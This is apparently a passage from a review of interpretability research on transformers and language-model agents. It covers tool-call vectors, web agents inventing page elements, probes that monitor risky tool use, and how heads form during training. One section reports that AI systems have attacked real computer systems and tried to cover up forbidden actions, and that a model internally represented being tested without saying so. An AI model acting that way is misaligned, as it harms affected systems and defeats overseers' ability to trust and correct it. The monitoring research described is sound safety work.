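Researchers can initialise a decision transformer with the weights of GPT-2, then fine-tune it on recorded episodes. This often improves results, even though GPT-2 was trained on text. In *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Zhao, Xu and colleagues trace part of the improvement to pretrained attention heads they call Markov heads.

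The definition uses the QK circuit. Multiply a head's query and key matrices to get a square matrix $A$. The head is a Markov head if every diagonal entry of $A$ is positive and the diagonal entries are, on average, much larger in size than the rest:

$$\frac{\text{mean of } |A_{ii}|}{\text{mean of } |A_{ij}| \text{ for } i \neq j} > r$$

Zhao and colleagues set $r$ to 8. A matrix like this gives a high score when a vector is compared with itself. If the entries of two token vectors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score of one with itself is the sum of the diagonal of $A$, while the expected score between the two is zero. Each token therefore attends mostly to itself. When the agent predicts an action, the last token is the current state, so the head attends mostly to that state. This happens even with newly initialised token vectors, before the agent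 has learned anything about its task.

In GPT-2's first layer, heads 1, 5 and 10 fit the definition both before and after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues zeroed each head's output and found that these three had the largest effects on the predicted action. Zero ablation may exaggerate their importance in this ranking.

Attending to the current state suits some tasks better than others. The agents initialised from GPT-2 did well at controlling simulated walking and running robots, where the latest state contains most of the relevant information. In a maze task that requires earlier information, they did worse than a decision transformer trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues added a component that learns how much weight to give each head, which greatly reduced the gap in mazes. This fits their explanation, but the component also gave the network a new way to adapt.

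They also prove that a Markov head remains one during fine-tuning, but only for a limited number of training steps, which depends on the size of the weights and gradients and on the learning rate. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can never turn a Markov head into another kind goes further than this proof. The heads they checked did remain Markov heads after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Learning from reward without changing the weights

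Unlike the agents discussed so far, some agents get better at a new task as their record of past attempts grows, even though their weights also stay fixed. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. A natural explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm inside its forward pass, and researchers have proved that attention can implement such an algorithm.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. If $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of state $s$, the estimated value is $w\cdot\phi(s)$. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $R$, the update is

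$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(R + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi(s') - w\cdot\phi(s)\bigr)\,\phi(s)$$

Suppose the estimates are 2 for $s$ and 4 for $s'$, the reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The expression in the large brackets is 1 + 3.6 − 2 = 2.6. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and one feature per state, the estimate for $s$ rises from 2 to 2.26.

Over a whole record, the update sums a contribution from every past step, much as attention sums contributions from every position. Wang, Blaser and colleagues wrote down attention weights that make each layer perform exactly one such update, so a 15-layer network performs 15. The network updates the estimates in its activations without changing its own weights.

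A construction like this shows only what a transformer could do, so the researchers also trained transformers to estimate values on many random tasks, without specifying a method. The trained weights took the form that performs temporal-difference updates, which is much stronger evidence. Their theory shows only that, for one layer, training would keep such weights in place, not that it would always reach them. The networks also only evaluate a fixed policy and don't choose actions.

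Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extended the construction to two algorithms that improve the agent's choices. They proved that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. In experiments on small random tasks, the trained weights matched the construction. However, the network was trained to copy the algorithm's own updates, and a surrounding program used each update to choose the next actions.

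Both papers use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and tasks far simpler than Minecraft or chess. To show that a larger agent learns in the same way, researchers would have to find something like the error term in its activations, change it, and check that later actions shift as the update rule predicts. Improvement in play alone wouldn't show this, because many learning rules could produce it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents whose actions determine what they see next, and develops behavioural tests to distinguish the possible algorithms. It also covers agents that learn from search results or compiler errors instead of rewards, as language-model agents often do.

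## What has been explained in language models that act as agents

Researchers have explained parts of single decisions in language-model agents, such as whether to call a tool, but nobody has yet traced how attention heads produce an agent's behavior over a whole episode.

### What changes over many steps

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent and ran into three difficulties.

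Because the prompt grows with every step, the same information can appear in several places. This agent's prompt held the current page, a list of available actions and up to three earlier steps. When the researchers added noise to the action list, the agent often still made the same choice. In about half of the steps with a valid action, it had used the same page element earlier and could recover that element from its history. Someone who tested only the action list on those steps might have concluded that the agent doesn't use the list.

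Two runs also diverge after a single different action, which makes it hard to build the closely matched pairs that activation patching needs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and running the model again, hoping that it would name an element that wasn't there, but it did so in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action just 28.1% of the time, and their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means that both contain the same words. Swapping an activation between those runs would mix the effects of different pages, histories and options.

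A decision may form long before the model writes it down. This agent wrote a sentence of reasoning and then an action many tokens long. A researcher who examines only the forward pass that produces a wrong name may learn how the model writes the name, but not why the model chose that name.

### A web agent that invents page elements

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted 300 tasks on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. Its instructions were to choose only from the listed actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions named an element that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

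Aghzal and colleagues also applied the logit lens. When the agent invented a page element, the provisional answers in layers 21 to 27 converged on general labels such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". Layer 24 often produced the Chinese word for "search" before later layers switched to English. The model apparently selected a strategy first and then named the element that strategy required, whether or not the page had one.

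They trained linear probes to predict these errors. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random invented action higher than a random valid one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes did better at later positions, after the model had written its reasoning and part of the action.

The early signal may mean that the model has already committed to the error. But some pages probably make the error more likely than others, and the probe could be detecting those pages. Steering helps to distinguish these possibilities. Steering along the probe's direction at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of the invented actions and turned 10.8% of the valid ones into invented ones. Steering at the start of the selector, the part of the action that identifies the page element, fixed 85.4% and broke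 7.0%. The early signal therefore has some connection with the choice, but a much weaker one than the later signal has.

At the better result's rates, steering 1,000 actions with 326 errors would leave about 48 of those errors and add about 47 new ones. That is a large improvement, though the steering itself would cause about half of the remaining errors. The test was also small, probably with only 41 invented actions, since all the reported fix rates are multiples of 1/41. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task.

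Changing individual components worked far less well. The researchers added noise to each attention head, and separately multiplied each MLP's output by ten. Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but the results were often garbled strings, unlike the plausible "Search" that the model produces when it errs naturally. They then tried more than 40 combinations of heads and MLPs. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the errors and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

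Aghzal and colleagues conclude that many components share the computation. The results fit this conclusion, but making a head's output larger or smaller is a crude test. If a head attends to the wrong part of the page, tripling its output only strengthens the mistake. So there could be a smaller circuit that these interventions can't repair.

They had similar trouble finding which part of the input was responsible. When the agent wrote "Search", noise in the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. So the list contributes to the error, but it's still unclear what about a particular list leads the model to invent a search box.

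### Why the probe depends on the prompt format

The original prompts listed the actions in JSON. When Aghzal and colleagues switched to a numbered list with the same page elements, the probes became much less accurate. The same steering vector fixed 58.1% of the errors, down from 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of the valid actions.

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. Suppose that valid and invented actions differ by 2 along a direction that represents "this element is on the page" and by 2 along another that represents "about to copy a JSON entry". A probe that adds the two gets a gap of 4 between the groups. If the prompt lists elements by number instead of in JSON, the second difference disappears and the gap falls to 2, so random variation causes more mistakes. Every training prompt used JSON, so nothing in training favoured the more general direction.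 Steering along the combined direction has the same weakness, because part of the change no longer does anything useful.

Aghzal and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, but its features were no more general. The features that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the error.

### How a model decides to call a tool

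Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, avoided the problem of diverging runs by studying a single decision and changing one word in the prompt. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first output token shows whether it has decided to call a tool. It often calls a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code, but often answers in text when asked to "discuss" the same code. The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in such a verb, and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision.

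They patched activations from the "write" type of prompt into the "discuss" type. In early layers, patching worked at the verb, and in later layers it worked at the last token of the prompt. At layer 24, patching that last position produced a tool call on every held-out prompt. The average difference between the two types at this point gives what they call the tool-call vector:

$$\mu = \text{mean}\left(h_{\text{write}} - h_{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

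Adding $\mu$ to the "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call.

One might guess that "write" creates a signal to call the tool. Instead, the model calls the tool by default, and "discuss" suppresses the call. Gong, Han and colleagues showed this by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the probability of a call:

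| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | "Discuss" type of request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Role instructions and tool descriptions | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which shows how to write a tool call, creates the default. The tool descriptions make the model more sensitive to how the user words the request.

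Most of the suppression forms in layers 20 to 23, where MLPs contribute 77.7% of what the network writes along $\mu$ and attention heads 22.3%. The researchers broke the MLP outputs into features and turned off the five that suppressed tool calls the most. The model then called the tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts, so these features cause some of the suppression, but most of it remains without them.

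When the model is about to call a tool, three later attention heads, in layers 29 and 33, attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions, and they help produce the marker. Adding $\mu$ at layer 24 brought their contributions on "discuss" prompts close to the level on "write" prompts. These heads respond to a decision largely made in earlier layers, so someone who started from their attention patterns could easily mistake them for its source.

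The vector also worked on requests to search the web, query a database and send an email, after the researchers adjusted its length. It worked less well in real episodes, which were customer-service conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. The vector's direction clearly matters in long episodes, but other information must also support the calls that subtracting it didn't stop.

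Similar vectors exist in all seven models tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. The study covers only whether a model calls a tool, not which tool it picks or whether the call is correct. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off, but a model that reasons at length before acting may decide whether to call a tool during that reasoning.

### Monitoring tool use from inside

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to detect bad tool decisions before the agent acts. They trained one probe to predict whether a step requires a tool, and another to predict whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. Both probes take as input the activations of GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B just before the action. The labels came from recorded episodes and a list of tool types, with searches counted as low risk and account deletion as high risk.

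The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma when it used sparse autoencoder features. Probes on the raw activations did better, with 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the features because an auditor can inspect which ones triggered a warning.

GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The most promising result is that the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures, so the activations often contained evidence that a tool was needed even though the agent didn't call one.

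Other probe results are weaker than their accuracy suggests. The risk probe for GPT-OSS was right 90.3% of the time, but 876 of its 987 test cases were low risk, so predicting "low" every time would have scored 88.8%. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. On a second benchmark, the tool-need probe was right on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS. The error rates that Tatsat and Shater report imply that about 88% of those steps required a tool, so always predicting "yes" would have done about as well. The Gemma probe scored only 77.7%.

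They also set the ten most important features to zero, which reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction on four of ten steps. This tests what the probe depends on. They point out that showing that the same features affect the agent's tool calls would require changing them while the model generates its output.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Information is present in a network if a probe can read it from the activations, and used if changing it changes what the network does. Leela's overridden moves showed that a network can identify a good action but output another. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in three language models acting as agents.

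One of their environments, Grid, is a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. The agent sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt includes a map of everything it has seen. Luo and colleagues defined the value of an action as minus the number of steps left to the goal afterwards:

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

Here $s_a$ is the square the agent reaches by taking action $a$ in state $s$, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path on the known map, with unseen squares counted as open. If moving up leaves 3 steps to the goal and moving right leaves 5 because of a wall, the values are −3 and −5. In the other environment, a simulated online shop called WebShop, the value of clicking on a product is the average final reward over 40 sampled continuations of the episode.

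Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to rank the available actions, using activations from before the model wrote anything. They then compared the probe's top choice with the agent's:

| Environment and model | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
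| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers trained the probes on the right answers but didn't train the agents on these tasks. A probe might also compute part of the answer from other information, such as the map, which is easy to read from the activations. However, the Grid probes did well even when a known wall forced a detour and counting rows and columns to the goal gave the wrong ranking. So the activations contain information about the route around obstacles, but the agents often fail to act on it.

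To test whether the models use the quantity that the probe reads, Luo and colleagues first steered them along the probe's direction, which had little effect on which action they preferred. A direction that is good for reading a quantity may be poor for changing it. For example, suppose a higher value moves two activations together, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first activation is less noisy, so the probe relies on it, but later layers use only the second. Steering along (1, 0) then changes the probe's output but not the action, while steering along (1, 1) changes both.

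Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations actually move when values change. In Grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one marked a certain square as blocked and the other marked it as free. For each pair $i$, they recorded the change in the values read by the probe, $\Delta v_i$, and the change in the activations, $\Delta h_i$. They then fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the second from the first:

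$$\Delta h_i \approx B\,\Delta v_i$$

To make an action more attractive, they multiplied the desired change in value by $B$ and added the result to the activations. In later layers, this shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently than the probe's direction did. Neither random changes of the same size nor a version with scrambled training data or coordinates reproduced the pattern.

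This is evidence that later layers respond to changes that normally accompany a change in value, but it doesn't prove that they respond to value itself. Marking a square as blocked changes more than the value of a move, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so the added vector may also carry something like "that way is blocked".

In a final experiment, the probe chose the better action at each step and the new method pushed the model towards it. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30 of 100 Grid maps, up from 14, and the share of its episodes with repetitive back-and-forth moves fell from 85% to 64%. The other two models solved 6 and 9 more maps, which are small gains for 100 episodes. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models. Qwen2.5-32B had the largest increase, from 0.358 to 0.452.

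The readable information was therefore good enough to improve the agents' decisions. But Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 70 maps, and each task required fitting a separate probe and matrix $B$. For an agent on live websites, researchers would first need a way to judge which actions are good.

### What the laboratories say about deployed agents

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into components and explaining how these interact. Its current priorities include catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

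Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on agents. The first is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. The second is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to the decision.

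One of the team's tools for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

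Because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Like a probe, even an accurate description doesn't show that the model uses the information when it acts, so investigators still need to change the activation and see whether the action changes.

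## Following the formation of heads through saved checkpoints

The studies so far mostly examined networks after training had finished. Research that follows heads through saved checkpoints mostly uses small networks that predict text or solve toy problems, not agents, but the procedure would be the same for any transformer:

1. Decide how often to save. Checkpoints need to be closer together than the change of interest, and networks often change fastest early on. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, saved 100 checkpoints of one network at even intervals and another 90 at intervals that grew as training went on.
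2. Fix the evaluation set. If the test inputs differ between checkpoints, so may the scores, even if the network hasn't changed. Olsson and colleagues scored every checkpoint on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text.
3. Track behaviour and internal structure separately. Loss on repeated text is a measure of behaviour, and the attention a head gives to the previous token is an internal measure. A score that mixes the two can't show which changed first.
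4. Mark where each curve changes, using a fixed rule. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed their main curve and looked for points where it was almost flat. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat counts as flat.
5. Compare the checkpoints on either side of each change, using the same tools as on a finished network.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

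Language models usually predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. A score of −0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

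In models with at least two layers, the gap stayed below 0.15 early in training, grew to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and hardly changed afterwards. The internal measure, the prefix-matching score, is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should copy when random tokens repeat. Several heads' scores rose abruptly in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed neither change.

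Olsson and colleagues then compared how well the model predicted the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the window. The later model was better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, a pattern that would lead an induction head to make the same mistake.

Two changes that happen together may still have a common cause, so the researchers also altered the design of the network. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

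$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The key can now contain information about the previous token without help from an earlier head, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual.

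The evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones, partly because Olsson and colleagues saved checkpoints of the small models more often. They saved one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. The change took place between about 1 and 3 billion tokens in these models, a span that includes around 40 checkpoints. The large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had only about 15 checkpoints each, saved whenever the number of steps doubled. One came at 2.15 billion tokens, and where the number of tokens per step stayed the same, the next two came at 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls within the 2.5 to 5 billion window. With such wide gaps, two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

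The researchers also removed individual heads from the small models. In the small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run these tests on the large models, where MLPs may also contribute, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same link in a simpler task, in which a network has to copy the correct one of two labels from its context. At first the network picked between them at random. Its loss then dropped suddenly as second-layer heads began to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. The first-layer heads mattered only through the second layer, since removing the first layer's direct effect on the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values intact, lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

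### Measures that change while the loss is flat

A network's internals can change a great deal while its loss stays flat. Researchers look for such changes with progress measures, which improve gradually before the behaviour changes. The best-known case comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), in which a one-layer transformer was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37.

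The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It soon got all of these right, but did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). Its accuracy on them then rose to almost 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. Its score for each possible answer $c$ is approximately a sum of five waves:

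$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

For 100 + 50, the answer 37 makes $a+b-c$ equal to 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is as high as possible. For any other answer, the waves are out of step and partly cancel.

They then used the five frequencies to define two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the network's output, so it is low if the wave method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when these frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has memorised the answers, because memorised answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies.

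| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely change, but excluded loss rises because the network is coming to depend on the waves even for pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumps later, during cleanup, when the network loses its memorised solution. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, favours the wave method because it needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks didn't grok.

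However, nobody could have calculated these measures during training without already knowing the five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can show how a known ability developed, but it gives no warning of an unknown one and could miss a method the network used for a while and then dropped. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

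### Five stages of a two-layer transformer

Hoogland and colleagues studied a two-layer, attention-only language model of about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which doesn't require knowing in advance what the network will learn, and then looked for what had changed in each stage.

| Training steps | Main development | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
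| 0 to 900 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one | Predictions come close to the pair frequencies in the training text |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on these sequences improves, and removing position information starts to do harm |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads | Prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improves |
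| 17,000 to 50,000 | Convergence | No further major change found |

Each step used about 100,000 tokens, so the induction heads formed between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens of training. That is close to the timing in Olsson and colleagues' small models.

The induction circuit began to form before its attention patterns were recognisable. To detect this, Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly a second-layer head's keys depend on what a first-layer head writes:

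$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

Here $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ is the first head's OV matrix, and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ is the second head's QK matrix. The score is zero if the second head's keys don't depend on any direction the first head writes to. The heads that later formed the circuit began to connect through keys during the second stage, thousands of steps before the induction heads appeared.

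The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which had different random starting weights and data orders. In three runs, the last stage, "convergence", split into two, so it may include changes that the researchers' measures didn't capture. The bigram stage may also be unusually clear because the model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which makes each pair of tokens more frequent.

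### Two heads that learn to sort

Heads that end up performing different functions may have started with the same one. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer network with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The network receives the unsorted list and then outputs the sorted one, number by number. If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the network has just output 3, the next number is 5. The QK circuits find the smallest number in the list larger than the current one, and the OV circuits copy it.

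The network learned to sort within about a hundred steps. For a while afterwards, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers and the loss hardly changed. They then divided the numbers between them, each covering separate blocks. Loss fell again on lists like those in training, but not on lists whose numbers were closer together. The heads still divided the numbers when the researchers turned off weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only reason they do so.

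The outcome depended on how far apart the numbers in the training lists were. In the standard lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals reduced this to 2.2, the heads again divided the numbers among themselves, but one head's range then gradually shrank, and it switched from copying numbers to suppressing them. It came to resemble L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, except that it made the sorting network more confident, whereas L10H7 makes GPT-2 less confident. Someone who studied only the finished network could identify the suppressing head but wouldn't know that it had once copied numbers.

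### Why heads might start alike

Theories published in 2026 suggest why heads might first learn the same things and specialise later. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) proved that if an attention-only transformer starts training on ordinary text with small enough weights, all its layers initially learn approximately the same weights. These depend on simple statistics, such as which tokens follow each other and which appear in the same contexts.

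But the weight matrices grow at different rates. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $s\eta$ times a table of bigram statistics. The value matrices grow roughly with $(s\eta)^2$, and the matrices that match queries with keys roughly with $(s\eta)^4$. When $s\eta$ is 0.04, its square is 0.0016 and its fourth power is about 0.0000026. A network can therefore start using bigrams long before its heads attend selectively, which fits the first stage that Hoogland and colleagues observed. The proof covers only early training and doesn't explain how the layers later diverge.

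In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied how heads diverge in a much simpler model. One token in each sequence contains a signal and the others contain only noise. The model averages the outputs of several heads, which have to find the signal. Part of the signal is the same on average across sequences, and all heads quickly learn this part together. Other parts vary, and the heads must specialise to learn them.

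Specialising takes longer because two heads with identical weights would receive identical updates. The heads can diverge only if small random differences between them grow. With token vectors of length $D$, a head's initial alignment with one of the varying parts is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.01 for $D$ = 10,000. If this alignment doubles every unit of training time, it takes about 6.6 units to reach 1. With $D$ = 1,000,000, the alignment starts at 0.001 and takes about 10 units.

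The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of $D$, while the time to learn the common part doesn't depend on $D$. In a simulation with $D$ = 10,000, the heads began to learn the common part after about 1 unit of time and to specialise after about 10. This shows that ordinary training can produce a long delay followed by specialisation. The model leaves out most of a transformer, though, so real heads may specialise for other reasons.

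### Abilities that vanish and heads that change roles

A network can gain an ability during training and lose it before training ends, so the finished network won't show it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied one such ability in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They showed a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The network could label the third character by copying the matching label from the context. It could also memorise the labels of all 12,800 kinds of character, because these never changed during training.

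To find out which strategy the network was using, the researchers swapped the labels. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. In the test, the network is given X with 25 and Y with 24, then has to label X. It outputs 25 if it relies on the context and 24 if it relies on memory.

The network first learned to rely on the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it gradually switched to relying on memory. Its final strategy was a hybrid in which it remembered which label belonged to the character, but could give that label only if the label appeared in the context.

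Singh and colleagues located the change by combining parts of different checkpoints. They first combined the second layer and output weights from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Except at very early checkpoints, these networks behaved like the originals, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. When the researchers instead fixed the first layer and varied the second, behaviour no longer changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. So the switch took place in the first layer, where previous-token heads began attending to their own position. The second-layer induction heads stayed almost unchanged and were part of the new strategy.

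The two strategies also helped each other. When the researchers randomised the labels so that the answer could come only from the context, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second-layer and output weights from the end of the original run, although by then the original network had stopped relying on the context. Weights from a run that had never allowed in-context learning also helped, but only if they came from checkpoints between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. The researchers could stop in-context learning from vanishing by making the matching character in the context an exact copy of the one in the question.

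A one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy, but studying this network only at the end of training could wrongly suggest that the strategy requires two layers. Removing the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys lowered accuracy on the hybrid strategy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The checkpoints suggest that accuracy fell because the hybrid shares parts with an earlier strategy that did need both layers.

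Different heads can also take over a role during training while the algorithm stays the same, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). If one head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.8 to 0.1 while another's rose from 0.1 to 0.8, someone who tracked only the first head would conclude that the model was losing its induction mechanism. To avoid this mistake, researchers can score every head at every checkpoint and repeat their ablations on the heads that score highest at each one.

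## Measuring the shape of the loss around each head

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights near a checkpoint can vary without raising the loss. Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide training into stages, but researchers can also estimate it for one head at a time. If the estimates were reliable, they could show when and where a mechanism forms, even in a model too large to analyze head by head.

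### How fast the volume shrinks

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Consider all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the checkpoint's own loss. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, fewer settings qualify, and the volume $V$ that they fill shrinks:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The exact law can include a logarithmic factor, which doesn't change $\lambda$.

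For a single weight $u$ with loss $u^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $u$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The length of that interval is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Each additional weight that adds its own squared term to the loss raises $\lambda$ by another 1/2. A weight that adds a fourth-power term instead raises it by 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss leaves it unchanged.

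With two weights and a loss of $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ by 0.3 and lowering $v$ by 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the sum. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ therefore form a strip along the line $u+v=0$. If $\epsilon$ falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the strip becomes half as wide and its area halves. Since $(1/4)^{1/2} = 1/2$, the LLC is the exponent 1/2, although there are two weights. With a loss of $u^2+v^2$, the region would be a disc, its area would fall to a quarter, and the LLC would be 1.

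Researchers can refine the LLC in two ways. To get a weight-refined LLC, they vary only one component of the network, such as a head. To get a data-refined LLC, they use the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. For an agent that learns from reward, they can replace the loss with a measure of how much reward the agent misses.

The LLCs of separate heads don't add up to the LLC of the group. If $u$ in the strip example belongs to one head and $v$ to another, each head has an LLC of 1/2, and so does the pair.

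### Estimating the LLC

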